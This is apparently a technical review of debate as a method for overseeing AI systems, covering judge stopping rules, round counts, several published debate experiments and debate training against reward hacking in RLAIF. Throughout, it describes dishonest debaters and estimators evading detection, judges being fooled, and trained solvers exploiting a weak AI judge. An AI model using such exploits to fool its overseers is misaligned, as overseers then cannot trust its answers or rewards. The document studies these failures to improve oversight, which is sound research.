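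If Alice's argument is less stable than the rules assume, an honest prover may lose. The protection against dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the protocol as erring on the side of safety. That is reasonable if rejecting an argument only means that nobody acts on it, but in training the rejection would still penalise a true answer. They suggest that debaters could give computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims based on uncertain evidence.

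The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim it makes, although it needs only one stable way of splitting the question. Even then, the guarantee covers only average rewards, so a single debate can still favour the wrong side. These results are theoretical, and an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, which the 2026 version corrects.

The protocol also depends on the debate reaching its last round. Each round's reward is ρ times the previous round's, so with ρ = 4 and four rounds, the last counts 64 times as much as the first. A dishonest estimator can give false probabilities that agree with one another until the last round, which is the only one that compares them with a person's judgement. If a round limit or an impatient judge ended the debate one round early, that estimator would never be caught.

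## Experiments in which the judge decides when to stop

People who judge debates can make the same mistake as the judge of the painting, who stopped at 95% confidence and chose the false answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues at New York University, 2023) provides the main evidence, from an experiment with human debaters and judges. The judge could end the debate after any round and lost a small fraction of a point for each extra round they asked for.

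### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, and used science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. They chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that every reader got right with unlimited time. Each debate set the right answer against the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters, not the judge, had read the story.

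1. The judge states how likely each answer is. In nine debates out of ten, both started between 45% and 55%.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's. It can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation from the story.
3. The judge reads both statements, gives new probabilities, and either ends the debate or asks for another round. The judge can also put questions to the debaters, who see the probabilities.
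4. In each later round, debater A writes first and debater B second, and the judge then decides again whether to stop.

Debater B therefore had the last word in any debate that went past the opening statements. Random assignment made B equally likely to be honest or dishonest.

In each round, the judge can see at most 1.8% of an average story, so reading all of it would take more than fifty rounds. The 154 debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed about 3.5% of the story. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of these debates.

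In 96 consultancies, judges were right 74% of the time after an average of four rounds. The consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge had as much to read as in a debate. The difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues added consultancy late in the experiment, when some participants had changed, but correcting for who was judging barely changed the result. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage, with 78% accuracy against 80% for consultancy.

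Later experiments have mostly used AI systems as judges and fixed the number of turns in advance. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports no improvement from more turns, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports no measurable loss from removing rebuttals. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) again used QuALITY questions, but to train the debaters. The 2023 experiment is still the best source on when human judges choose to stop.

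### What another round is worth

Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05t$$

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is certain and right scores 0 before the length penalty, and one who says 50% scores −1. The unit is the bit, the amount a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

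With this formula, judges get the best average score by reporting what they believe. A judge who bluffs and gives 99% to the wrong answer scores −6.6, a penalty equal to that for 133 extra rounds. The score affected only a judge's place on a leaderboard, since judges earned the same hourly wage whatever they scored.

Suppose a judge has confidence c in one answer, and that answers held with this confidence really are right a share c of the time. The best possible round would reveal the truth for certain and bring the score, apart from the penalty, to 0. Another round can therefore add at most

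$$H(c) = -c\log_2 c - (1-c)\log_2(1-c)$$

to the judge's expected score. The last column of the table assumes that a round either settles the question completely or teaches the judge nothing.

| Judge's confidence | Most that another round can be worth | Chance of settling the question that justifies the 0.05 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.88 bits | 6% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 11% |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 17% |
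| 99% | 0.08 bits | 62% |

Once the judge is more than about 99.4% confident, another round is never worth holding. If a judge is 99% confident and that confidence is accurate, it is right to stop unless the next round will probably settle the question.

It usually wasn't. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. If a judge says 99% and is right 88% of the time, a round that settles the question is worth 0.81 bits on average, ten times what the judge thinks. It would justify the penalty with a 6% chance of settling the question instead of 62%. For a judge who says 95%, the value is 0.58 bits, twice what the judge thinks. An overconfident judge can therefore follow the scoring rule perfectly and still stop too soon. (The 88% is an average over everyone at 95% or above, so accuracy at exactly 99% may have been different.)

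The judges' overconfidence also shows in their average score for human debates, which was −0.89, or roughly −0.8 before the length penalty. They would have scored about −0.63 if they had picked the same answers but reported 84% confidence every time.

The penalty was probably stricter than Michael and colleagues intended. They chose 0.05 because a judge at 90% would gain from another round even if it raised their confidence by only two percentage points. This is correct if the rise to 92% is guaranteed, which makes the round worth 0.067 bits. But a judge who is sure that the next round will raise their confidence should already be more confident. A more realistic round might move the judge to 98% or to 82% with equal probability. That round is worth 0.058 bits, barely more than the 0.05 penalty, although it would change the judge's confidence by eight points.

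Michael and colleagues acknowledge that judges often stopped too early anyway, and suggest that the time and effort of judging another round also discouraged them from continuing.

### Eight debates that ended too soon

Michael and colleagues read every debate that a judge got wrong and labelled the cause of the mistake. In 25% of them, the judge had stopped after a single round. In another 8%, the judge had stopped immediately after switching to the other answer. These percentages fit a total of 24 mistaken debates, so they represent six and two cases. With so few cases, the true share of mistakes that involve an early stop could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

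Stopping after one round is risky because the debaters write their opening statements simultaneously, so neither has replied to the other. Stopping right after a switch gives one debater the last word.

One of the one-round debates was about *The Avenger*, a story that opens just after the narrator, Robert, has killed a man named Peter. The question was what the reader can understand about this scene by the end. The honest debater argued that Robert is a logical being who nevertheless feels emotion about the killing, and quoted his description of an inner emptiness and a tear on his cheek. The dishonest debater argued that cold logic has won Robert over completely. It summarised the plot, in which Peter helps to create superhumans to fight alien invaders, and quoted Robert telling Peter that he is a being of logic who doesn't comprehend hate, fear, joy or love.

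The judge started at even odds. After these two statements, the judge complained that the honest debater relied on early information and argued weakly, and ended the debate at 70% for the false answer. The judge admitted they wouldn't normally do this after one round, but thought "there is likely to be no follow up".

The honest debater could easily have replied in a second round. The question was about the opening scene, so the judge needed evidence from early in the story. The dishonest debater's own summary places Robert's speech about logic in a flashback. Robert made his claim to have no emotions before he killed Peter, and the tear came afterwards.

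A 70% judgement is not very confident, though Michael and colleagues present it as highly confident. At 70%, another round could have been worth up to 0.88 bits, almost eighteen times the penalty. The judge seems to have stopped because they underestimated what the debaters could still say, since neither extreme confidence nor the penalty explains the decision.

In a debate about the story *The Cool War*, another judge was just as wrong after one round but continued the debate. The question was why a Russian spy, Pashkov, sold small arms to two Cubans. The true answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the false one was that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge gave the false answer a 70% chance of being right, partly because the honest debater's evidence didn't seem to mention arms.

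In the second round, the honest debater pointed out that its quotation had mentioned "a cache of small arms". The judge admitted overlooking this and moved to 60% for the true answer. The judge could have stopped there but asked how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which he leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car, and the judge finished at 99% for the true answer. The two rounds after the opening statements turned a likely dishonest win into a correct verdict.

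Extra rounds helped the judge much less in a consultancy on the same question. A dishonest consultant spoke eleven times, and the judge still ended up 60% confident in the false answer. The judge suspected that the consultant was hiding evidence, but there was no opponent to produce it.

### Did stopping early cause the mistakes?

Michael and colleagues chose these transcripts to illustrate their points, so the transcripts show that an extra round can help but not how often it does. The 25% figure doesn't show this either, because it is the share of wrongly judged debates that ended after one round, and the error analysis gives no matching figure for correctly judged debates. If a quarter of those also ended after one round, there would be no sign that judges were more likely to err in short debates.

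Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so at most about 30% of them, or about 45 debates, can have ended after one round. If 45 did and six of those were judged wrongly, the error rate was 13%, slightly lower than the 16% for all debates. If only 15 did, six mistakes would be an error rate of 40%. The reported mean and standard deviation are consistent with either. Michael and colleagues released their data, so someone could find the missing number by counting the debates that ended after one round.

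Even a full count would leave some doubt about how safe it is to stop early. Judges probably stop early when one side looks much stronger, and many of those debates will be easy, so stopping after one round would look safer than it is on a hard question.

The mistaken debates also had other causes. The counts below follow from the published percentages, and a single debate can appear in several rows.

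| Cause of the mistake | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater or consultant left out important evidence | 11 | 5 |
| Judge missed a clear argument for the truth | 9 | 5 |
| Dishonest side exploited a false intuition | 7 | 6 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 | 2 |
| Debaters did not respond to each other | 5 | 0 |
| Judge stopped right after switching sides | 2 | 1 |
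| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 13 |

The most common problem in debates was that the honest debater left out important evidence, which happened in 46% of the mistakes. Michael and colleagues see this as a reason for optimism, since more skilled debaters should leave out less. They add that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too.

These causes are hard to separate from length. Mistaken debates have more than two labels on average. An honest debater who forgets a good quotation in its opening statement can present it later only if there is a second round. In the debate about Pashkov, the judge had missed something, and the honest debater pointed it out in the second round. Extra rounds might therefore prevent more than the eight mistakes labelled as early stops.

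They can also lead a judge away from the truth. In a debate about the story *Stalemate in Space*, the question was whether an official named Perat manipulated a woman named Evelyn or trusted her because she had fooled him. The second answer was correct. The honest debater, debater B, made a false claim about who had killed Evelyn's father, and its opponent challenged the claim.

| After round | Judge's belief in the true answer |
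|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 1% |

This judge would have been right to stop after the second round, just after switching to the true answer. In the third round, the judge suspected that B seemed better only because B spoke after A. That suspicion was reasonable, but here it counted against the true answer, and the judge switched back to the false one. After one more round, the judge was almost certain that the false answer was correct.

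### One compulsory extra round

Michael and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which they call easy. Judges could be made to wait at least one extra round after the first round and after any change of preferred answer, or they could be given a larger reward for being right. There appears to be no published test of either remedy. An experiment that fixes the number of rounds in advance can't test them, because its judges don't choose when to stop.

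If an extra round had corrected all eight early stops and done no harm elsewhere, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some of the eight judges would have kept their answer and some judges who were right would have changed theirs. Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have reached only about 92.5%, because some questions had disputable or wrong answers.

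A larger reward would do little about overconfidence. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty, so a judge at 99% would ask for another round if that round had at least a 31% chance of settling the question, down from 62%. That judge would still see most worthwhile rounds as a waste. The reward would matter even less to the judge of *The Avenger*, for whom the penalty was already tiny compared with what another round could be worth. A compulsory round is more promising because it doesn't depend on the judge's estimate of what they might learn.

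The compulsory extra round can help only if the missing reply fits into it. In the painting debate, one extra round would have been far too few. A dishonest debater who knows the rule could also save an objection for the compulsory round. If the objection changes the judge's mind, the rule requires another round, which gives the honest debater a chance to answer. But if every round changed the judge's mind, the debate would never end without a cap on rounds, and a cap would bring back the advantage of the last word.

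A randomised experiment could measure the benefit of continuing a debate after the judge asks to stop. Each time a judge asked, the experimenter would toss a coin to decide whether to end the debate or continue for one more round. Comparing the two groups would show how many wrong verdicts the extra round corrects and how many right ones it reverses. Random assignment would also prevent bias from judges stopping earlier on easier questions.

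Letting the debaters decide when to stop also causes problems. In pilot debates, Michael and colleagues had the debaters take turns until both agreed to end. These debates often ended too early because the honest debater knew the answer and overestimated how convincing its argument was to someone who didn't. Judges were left with basic confusions unaddressed. Other debaters kept arguing about the same point because they were unsure whether they had refuted it. Ending a debate by resignation could fail in the same way.

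Michael and colleagues argue that debaters have less reason to lie when the judge decides when to stop than under a fixed limit, because there might always be another round in which the opponent could expose them. This protection was incomplete in their experiment, because debaters saw the judge's probabilities after every round and could guess when the end was near.

A debater who is ahead can also ask the judge to stop. In a debate over who owned an asteroid, the honest debater declared the debate over in its opening statement and repeated the request in the next round. The judge, already 85% confident in the honest debater's answer, asked the opponent for evidence instead. The opponent gave none in two further rounds, and the judge ended at 99%. A dishonest debater could have made the same request just as easily, and a judge who tests the leading answer this way loses only 0.05 points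 per round.

The best judges may not need a rule for when to stop. Two of them were right in all 36 debates they judged, and every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Practice may explain part of their accuracy, since Michael and colleagues held regular feedback sessions about debates that had gone wrong. They did not test whether training judges makes them stop at better moments.

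### A model judge that hardly ever stops

In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) let an AI judge decide after each round whether to continue the debate or vote. They used GPT-3.5 for the judge and both debaters, on 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY. Only the debaters could read the text. The judge began each reply with a marker for continuing or voting and ended it with a probability for each answer. They instructed the judge in the prompt to use as few rounds as it could without losing much accuracy, and to vote by round five at the latest.

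The judge almost always chose to continue, so in practice these were five-round debates. In the standard version, it often gave both answers probabilities close to 50%. Across the experiment, its probabilities moved further apart only in round five, when the prompt told it that no rounds remained and that it had to vote. Nothing else about the last round was different, which suggests that the instruction produced the extra confidence.

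The experiment also tested whether randomness helps debaters. Chen and colleagues tried adding noise to the probabilities that each debater saw, making the debaters' choice of words more random, and doing both at once. With both changes, the judge chose the right answer more often (p = 0.045) and reached a verdict more often (p = 0.035). This is weak evidence because it comes from one-tailed tests on 100 questions and the researchers compared several versions.

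One of the published transcripts shows why the extra rounds achieved so little. The debaters disagreed about why an article on a wealthy magazine publisher lists so many prices. One said they were there to show how careless the New York elite is with money, and the other said they were there to show how generously people spend such sums. Statements were limited to 500 characters. In rounds three, four and five, both debaters started with nearly the same introduction and the same quotation, and the limit cut them off before they could explain what the quotation proved. The judge kept asking for more evidence. Its belief in the first answer was 50%, 60%, 70% and 70% after the first four rounds, and it voted for that answer when its belief was 60%.

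In a second debate on the same question, with noise added to the probabilities and the sides swapped, the judge chose the other answer at 70%. The dishonest debater must have won at least one of the two debates, even though both used all five rounds. Debater A won both times, but two debates are too few to show that the judge favoured whichever debater was in position A.

Human judges had a similar experience when GPT-4 debated. Those debates lasted 3.8 rounds on average, longer than the debates between people, yet Michael and colleagues found that judges learned almost nothing per round. About 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations. Judges scored −1.20 on average, worse than the −1 they would have scored by stopping at the start with even odds. When GPT-4 debated the question about Pashkov, the judge listened for seven rounds, called the argument circular and ended with 65% confidence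 in the right answer.

GPT-3.5 and the 2023 version of GPT-4 are much weaker than current models, which might make better use of a fourth or fifth round, both as debaters and as judges. The judges' incentives also differed between the two experiments. The human judges received a 0.05 penalty for every round and sometimes stopped too soon, while GPT-3.5 was only told to be brief and almost never stopped before it had to. Giving a model judge the same penalty would show whether it can tell a round worth hearing from one that repeats the last.

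## Experiments that vary the number of rounds

Fixing the number of rounds in advance prevents the judge from ending the debate too soon, so comparing short debates with long ones shows how much the later rounds help. In feature debate they help a great deal, because the judge always reaches the truth given enough rounds. The main comparisons with AI debaters in 2024 found no such benefit.

### The 2024 experiments

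In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges about science fiction stories that only the debaters had read, as in the New York University experiment, but the debaters were language models. The debaters wrote at the same time in each round, and a tool marked which of their quotations came from the story. A standard debate had three rounds with at most 150 words per argument, so at most 900 words in all. With the most persuasive debaters, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and model judges 76%. Without any help, they were right 60% and 48% of the time.

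Khan and colleagues also ran debates of up to six rounds. A weaker model judge became less accurate after the second round, and they infer that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive as the rounds continue. In consultancy, accuracy rose instead.

When Khan and colleagues had a model pick the most persuasive of several drafts, the honest debater gained more than the dishonest one, and judges became more accurate. Judges can apparently benefit from better arguments even if hearing more arguments makes them less accurate.

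Extra rounds may affect consultancy and debate differently because a consultancy judge asks questions between the expert's statements, while the judge of a standard debate stays silent. Each extra round of consultancy therefore gives the judge another chance to ask for missing evidence. Extra rounds also make a debate longer. At 150 words per argument, a six-round debate has 1,800 words, twice as many as a three-round one, so any harm could come from the extra reading as well as the extra replies.

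*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind paper, covers a wider range of questions, with 128 sampled from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Changing the number of turns seemed to have little effect.

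On six of the nine tasks, the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and debate gave at best a small advantage over letting a weaker judge answer alone, so an extra turn could hardly add much. The samples were also too small to rule out modest effects on any one task. With 128 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* cites two experiments from 2022, by Parrish and colleagues, with human debaters and judges. The debates lasted one or two turns, and neither length made the judges significantly more accurate.

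### One critique or a longer exchange

The most detailed evidence on later rounds comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which compares two versions of the same debate.

1. A proposer, which is a language model, writes a solution to a problem.
2. A critic, a second copy of the model, says whether it agrees with the solution and gives its reasons.
3. In the full version, two rounds follow in which both speak at the same time. The short version skips this step.
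4. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

The researchers used 976 programming problems, graded with hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. Neither debater has to argue for an answer it believes is false. The critic can agree with the proposer, and both can win. The closest thing to a dishonest win is therefore a wrong solution that the judge accepts, although the proposer may have made an honest mistake.

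The last two columns show results without and with the two later rounds. The last one follows from the published error rates and covers only the problems the proposer got wrong.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by the later rounds | All verdicts that were wrong | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 1 of 120 | 9.2% → 8.3% | 24% → 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 7 of 119 | 20.0% → 19.3% | 49% → 47% |
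| gpt-oss-20B (code) | 63 of 982 | 18.0% → 16.9% | 46% → 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 36 of 976 | 11.3% → 12.1% | 30% → 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (code) | 132 of 988 | 22.6% → 22.4% | 32% → 43% |

For the first four judges, the later rounds changed few verdicts and improved accuracy little. Where debate helped, nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement. Qwen3.5-35B accepted about 64% of wrong solutions when it saw only the solution, and 30% when it had also read the critic's first statement. The two later rounds roughly doubled the amount of text the models processed but did not lower the 30% rate further.

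Qwen3-4B, the smallest judge, is the exception. The later rounds changed 132 of its verdicts, but about 67 of the changes were corrections and 65 were new mistakes. In 104 of the changes, the judge switched from rejecting the solution to accepting it, and in the other 28 it switched from accepting to rejecting. Overall, it accepted more right solutions and more wrong ones, in almost equal numbers.

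Its total error rate therefore stayed the same, but wrong solutions were accepted far more often, an increase too large to attribute to chance. The proposer's replies saved some correct programs from mistaken criticism, as intended, but they also saved a similar number of faulty programs.

The small rise in errors for Qwen3.5-35B may come from its instructions, which told it to distrust the proposer's defence and work through its own example. In some of the debates where the later rounds turned acceptance into rejection, both debaters had said the program was correct, but the judge reported a bug that didn't exist. In one case, it claimed that a program would overwrite the wrong item in a list, although the line above ruled that out. When the researchers simplified the instructions, this judge scored the same with and without the later rounds.

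These results fit the theory better than they first seem to. A program is correct only if it works for every valid input, so one flaw is enough to show that it is incorrect, as with the ten-step proof. When the critic uses its opening statement to point out such a flaw, later rounds may add little.

Later rounds also can't supply an objection that neither debater has noticed. The critic paired with Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with about half of the proposer's wrong solutions. In those debates, neither debater argued for the correct solution, and the rules didn't allow them to change positions later.

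### People and models before and after three rounds

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports an experiment in which humans and AI models judged the same debates. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion, and each paired a true statement with a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again after it.

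Because each judge answered twice, the published percentages show how many changed their minds in each direction.

| Judges | Right before | Right after | Started right, ended wrong | Started wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 people, debate | 41% | 58% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| 80 people, consultancy | 51% | 49% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 190 debate verdicts | 85% | 79% | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 |
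| Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, 396 debate verdicts | 52% | 51% | 31 of 207 | 25 of 189 |

Debate misled few of the people who started out right and corrected about a third of those who started out wrong. Consultancy moved people from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. It also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100 without making them more accurate.

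The human result is encouraging but less decisive than the title suggests. The dishonest debater still won 42% of the time, and with 92 people, the resulting 58% accuracy is not clearly better than guessing. Including two other groups, 232 people in all who also read debates alone before discussing them with others, gives firmer evidence that debate helped. Of the 324 people, 157 were right before the debate and 190 after it, because debate corrected 58 people and misled 25.

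Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have done worse partly because it had less room to improve. It answered most questions correctly before the debate, and debate misled about one in ten of the judges who started out right, the same share as in the first group of people. To test judges who started out wrong more often, the researchers told half of the Claude judges to hold a false general belief, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Overall starting accuracy was then close to 50%, and debate still didn't help. However, the researchers told these judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a judge that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

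Other models gave different results without assigned beliefs. With three rounds of debate, GPT-5.2 improved as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

This experiment compares three rounds with none, so it can't show what the second and third rounds added. The first round might have produced all of the human judges' improvement, and the later rounds might even have reduced it. Asking separate groups of judges to decide after one, two and three rounds would show how much each round contributed.

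In one experiment, a group of 127 people discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes after it ended. Their accuracy hardly changed, from 63% to 62%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Under threshold stopping, a judge might therefore become confident enough to stop through discussion that adds no accuracy. Confidence was somewhat informative in this experiment, but even judges who put theirs at 85 or higher were right only 75% of the time.

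### Accuracy and dishonest wins

In a debate between a true answer and a false one, the dishonest debater wins whenever the judge picks the false answer, so the 88% accuracy that Khan and colleagues report for human judges means that dishonest debaters won 12% of debates. But average accuracy doesn't show how many dishonest wins the extra rounds caused. If a third round corrected ten wrong verdicts and reversed ten correct ones, accuracy would stay the same, even though ten honest debaters lost because the debate continued.

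*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports changes in both directions, but only for the debate as a whole. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes closest to measuring the effect of extra rounds, because it reports accepted wrong solutions and rejected right ones separately, both with and without the later speeches. Judging by the error rate alone, the later rounds would seem harmless for Qwen3-4B.

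The researchers think that accepting a wrong solution is the more serious mistake in training. A designer who agrees should prefer the short debate for Qwen3-4B, even though both versions are equally accurate overall.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* measures dishonest wins in a different way. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it chooses itself, and its opponent argues for the other answer. When the first debater chose the wrong answer, judges were much better at rejecting it than in consultancy, where nobody argues against it. They were slightly less accurate than in consultancy when the debater chose correctly.

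### Why the theory and the experiments can disagree

Unlike the judge in feature debate, model judges often fail to update correctly on what the debaters say. In the last round of one programming debate, the critic pointed out the decisive fact that the program fails when its input is 0. The program prints 4 instead of 1. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied that the program handles 0 as a special case, which it doesn't, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

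This judge also seems to have checked less for itself once it had a critic to listen to. When it saw only the solution, it did its own checking in 67% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With the critic's opening added, the share fell to 16%, and with the full debate it was 31%. (Another AI model classified these verdicts and nobody has checked its labels against human ones, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

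The Claude judges with assigned beliefs also departed from the ideal by moving in opposite directions. Two judges who add up independent evidence, as in the painting debate, should move in the same direction after hearing the same facts, even if they started far apart. Instead, accuracy rose from 91% to 93% among judges with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% among those with the false belief. These changes are small enough to be chance, but they were larger when the researchers afterwards asked about a related question. If the pattern is real, more rounds would push such judges further apart instead of bringing them all to the truth.

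More rounds usually mean more words. In feature debate, a long debate is no harder to follow than a short one, because the judge never forgets or misreads anything. A real judge may lose track of which objections the other side has answered, and a small model may respond to how much text supports an answer instead of what the text shows. The Qwen3-4B results would fit this explanation, but they can't confirm it, because the full version had both more replies and more text.

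Real debaters also repeat themselves, whereas the K-round guarantee relies on a new relevant fact in every round. If both debaters run out of new things to say after the second round, a six-round debate gives the judge no more evidence than a two-round debate. In one debate over a correct program, the critic worked through the code by hand and left out a step that lowers a counter. The proposer pointed out the missing step, and the critic repeated the faulty calculation.

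Debaters can also make false claims, which feature debate doesn't allow. In a debate over American policy on supersonic passenger flights, the honest debater cited the Concorde, which was carrying passengers in the 1970s. The dishonest debater insisted that nobody had developed an aircraft capable of reliable commercial supersonic flight. A judge who knows little about aviation can't tell who is right by hearing each side repeat its claim. The debaters in this experiment had no tool for verifying quotations, so another round might not have produced better evidence.

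These results don't contradict the theorems, but they mean a designer can't assume that extra rounds will help a given model judge without testing that judge.

### What a clean test would vary

A cleaner experiment would vary the number of rounds and the total number of words separately. The table shows the word limit for each argument.

| Rounds | Words per argument, 900 in total | Words per argument, 1,800 in total |
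|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 450 |
| 3 | 150 | 300 |
| 6 | 75 | 150 |

Differences within a column would show the effect of splitting the same amount of text into more exchanges, and differences within a row would show the effect of having more to read. Going from three rounds to six at 150 words per argument changes both the number of exchanges and the amount of text.

The experimenter would also need to vary who speaks last. In some debates the debaters could speak simultaneously, and in the rest the honest debater could speak last half the time. If the dishonest debater won more often when it spoke last, the experimenter could see whether extra rounds reduced that advantage or only postponed it.

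The hardest thing to control is how many considerations a question needs. One way to control it would be to write stories about a contract with K conditions and ask whether the parties met all of them. The evidence for each condition would be in a different passage, and debaters could quote one passage per turn. This is another "and" question, so according to the theory, extra rounds should help mainly when the true answer is "yes" and K is large. If extra rounds didn't help even in those cases, and the honest debater had quoted every passage, the judge would be at fault.

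Different judges should decide the debate at each length, since someone who gave an opinion after two rounds may be reluctant to change it after six. The experimenter should also decide whether to tell the debaters the limit. Cutting off a six-round debate after two rounds takes little effort, but debaters who knew they had only two rounds might have argued differently.

Suppose judges decide the same debates with and without the extra rounds, and the extra rounds change one verdict in ten. Such an experiment would need about 860 debates to have an 80% chance of detecting a net change of three percentage points. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* has enough programming problems for that, but the 120 puzzles are too few.

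## Training debaters under word limits

The debaters in those experiments never learned from the verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, for example, tests models as they are and does not examine how useful debate would be for training them. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and training can make a judge's rare mistakes common.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. When the reward comes from a judge, a trick that wins is rewarded as much as a good argument. Suppose that one critique in a thousand is in capital letters, and that the judge tends to side with those critiques. This would hardly affect a test of debaters that aren't being trained, but in training the critic would use capitals more and more often, until most critiques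 had them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the model scores better by exploiting mistakes in the scoring, without getting better at the task. A length rule that looks harmless in a test can fail in the same way, because training rewards debaters for exploiting any weakness in the rule.

### One model as solver and critic

A team at Google DeepMind tested debate training with word limits in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The team trained one model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, both to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. It could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it,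 so the judge was the weaker model for most of the training.

The team compared three protocols, named after the order in which the solver, Alice, and the critic, Bob, speak.

- **A:** The solver writes a solution, and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct.
- **AB:** The critic responds to the solution before the judge decides.
- **ABA:** The solver also gets to answer the critique.

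The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each exchange. If six favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Critiques and rebuttals were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and a debater that went over lost reward in proportion to the excess. The limit did not apply to the solution or to the private reasoning each debater wrote before speaking.

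In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team explains that it keeps only the solver's first response after training. The critic may therefore lie, as long as the solver still learns to give correct answers.

### Wrong verdicts in both directions

The experiment doesn't assign the debaters a true or a false answer, so either one can win dishonestly. The solver does so when the judge accepts a wrong solution, and the critic does so when the judge rejects a right one. A solution counts as right if its final answer is correct, even if the reasoning is flawed.

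The team tracks both mistakes with one number, the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\frac{r_{+}\,w_{-} - r_{-}\,w_{+}}{\sqrt{R\,W\,N_{+}\,N_{-}}}$$

The judge accepts $r_{+}$ right solutions and rejects $r_{-}$, and it accepts $w_{+}$ wrong solutions and rejects $w_{-}$. The dishonest debater wins in the cases counted by $w_{+}$ and $r_{-}$. The denominator contains the totals: $R$ right solutions, $W$ wrong ones, $N_{+}$ accepted and $N_{-}$ rejected. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

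In an invented example, the judge sees 100 solutions, of which 70 are right.

| Situation | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct verdicts | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 of 70 | 5 of 30 | 85 | 0.66 |
| The solver has learned to fool the judge | 68 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 73 | 0.25 |
| The critic has learned to fool the judge | 7 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 36 | 0.11 |

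The coefficient falls no matter which debater is fooling the judge. The solver's reward would be misleading because it rises in the second row, which makes the hacking look like progress.

### Training with and without a critic

When the judge saw only solutions, the coefficient fell steadily. The solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient took much longer to fall, and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

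| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees the solution (A) | 72.6% |
| Judge who sees the solution and a critique (AB) | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. The gain is small, at two percentage points, and the team considers the stability more important because someone who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

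The comparison uses three training runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with the true answers. The team puts the probability that debate really had the higher peak at 99.9%, but says this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

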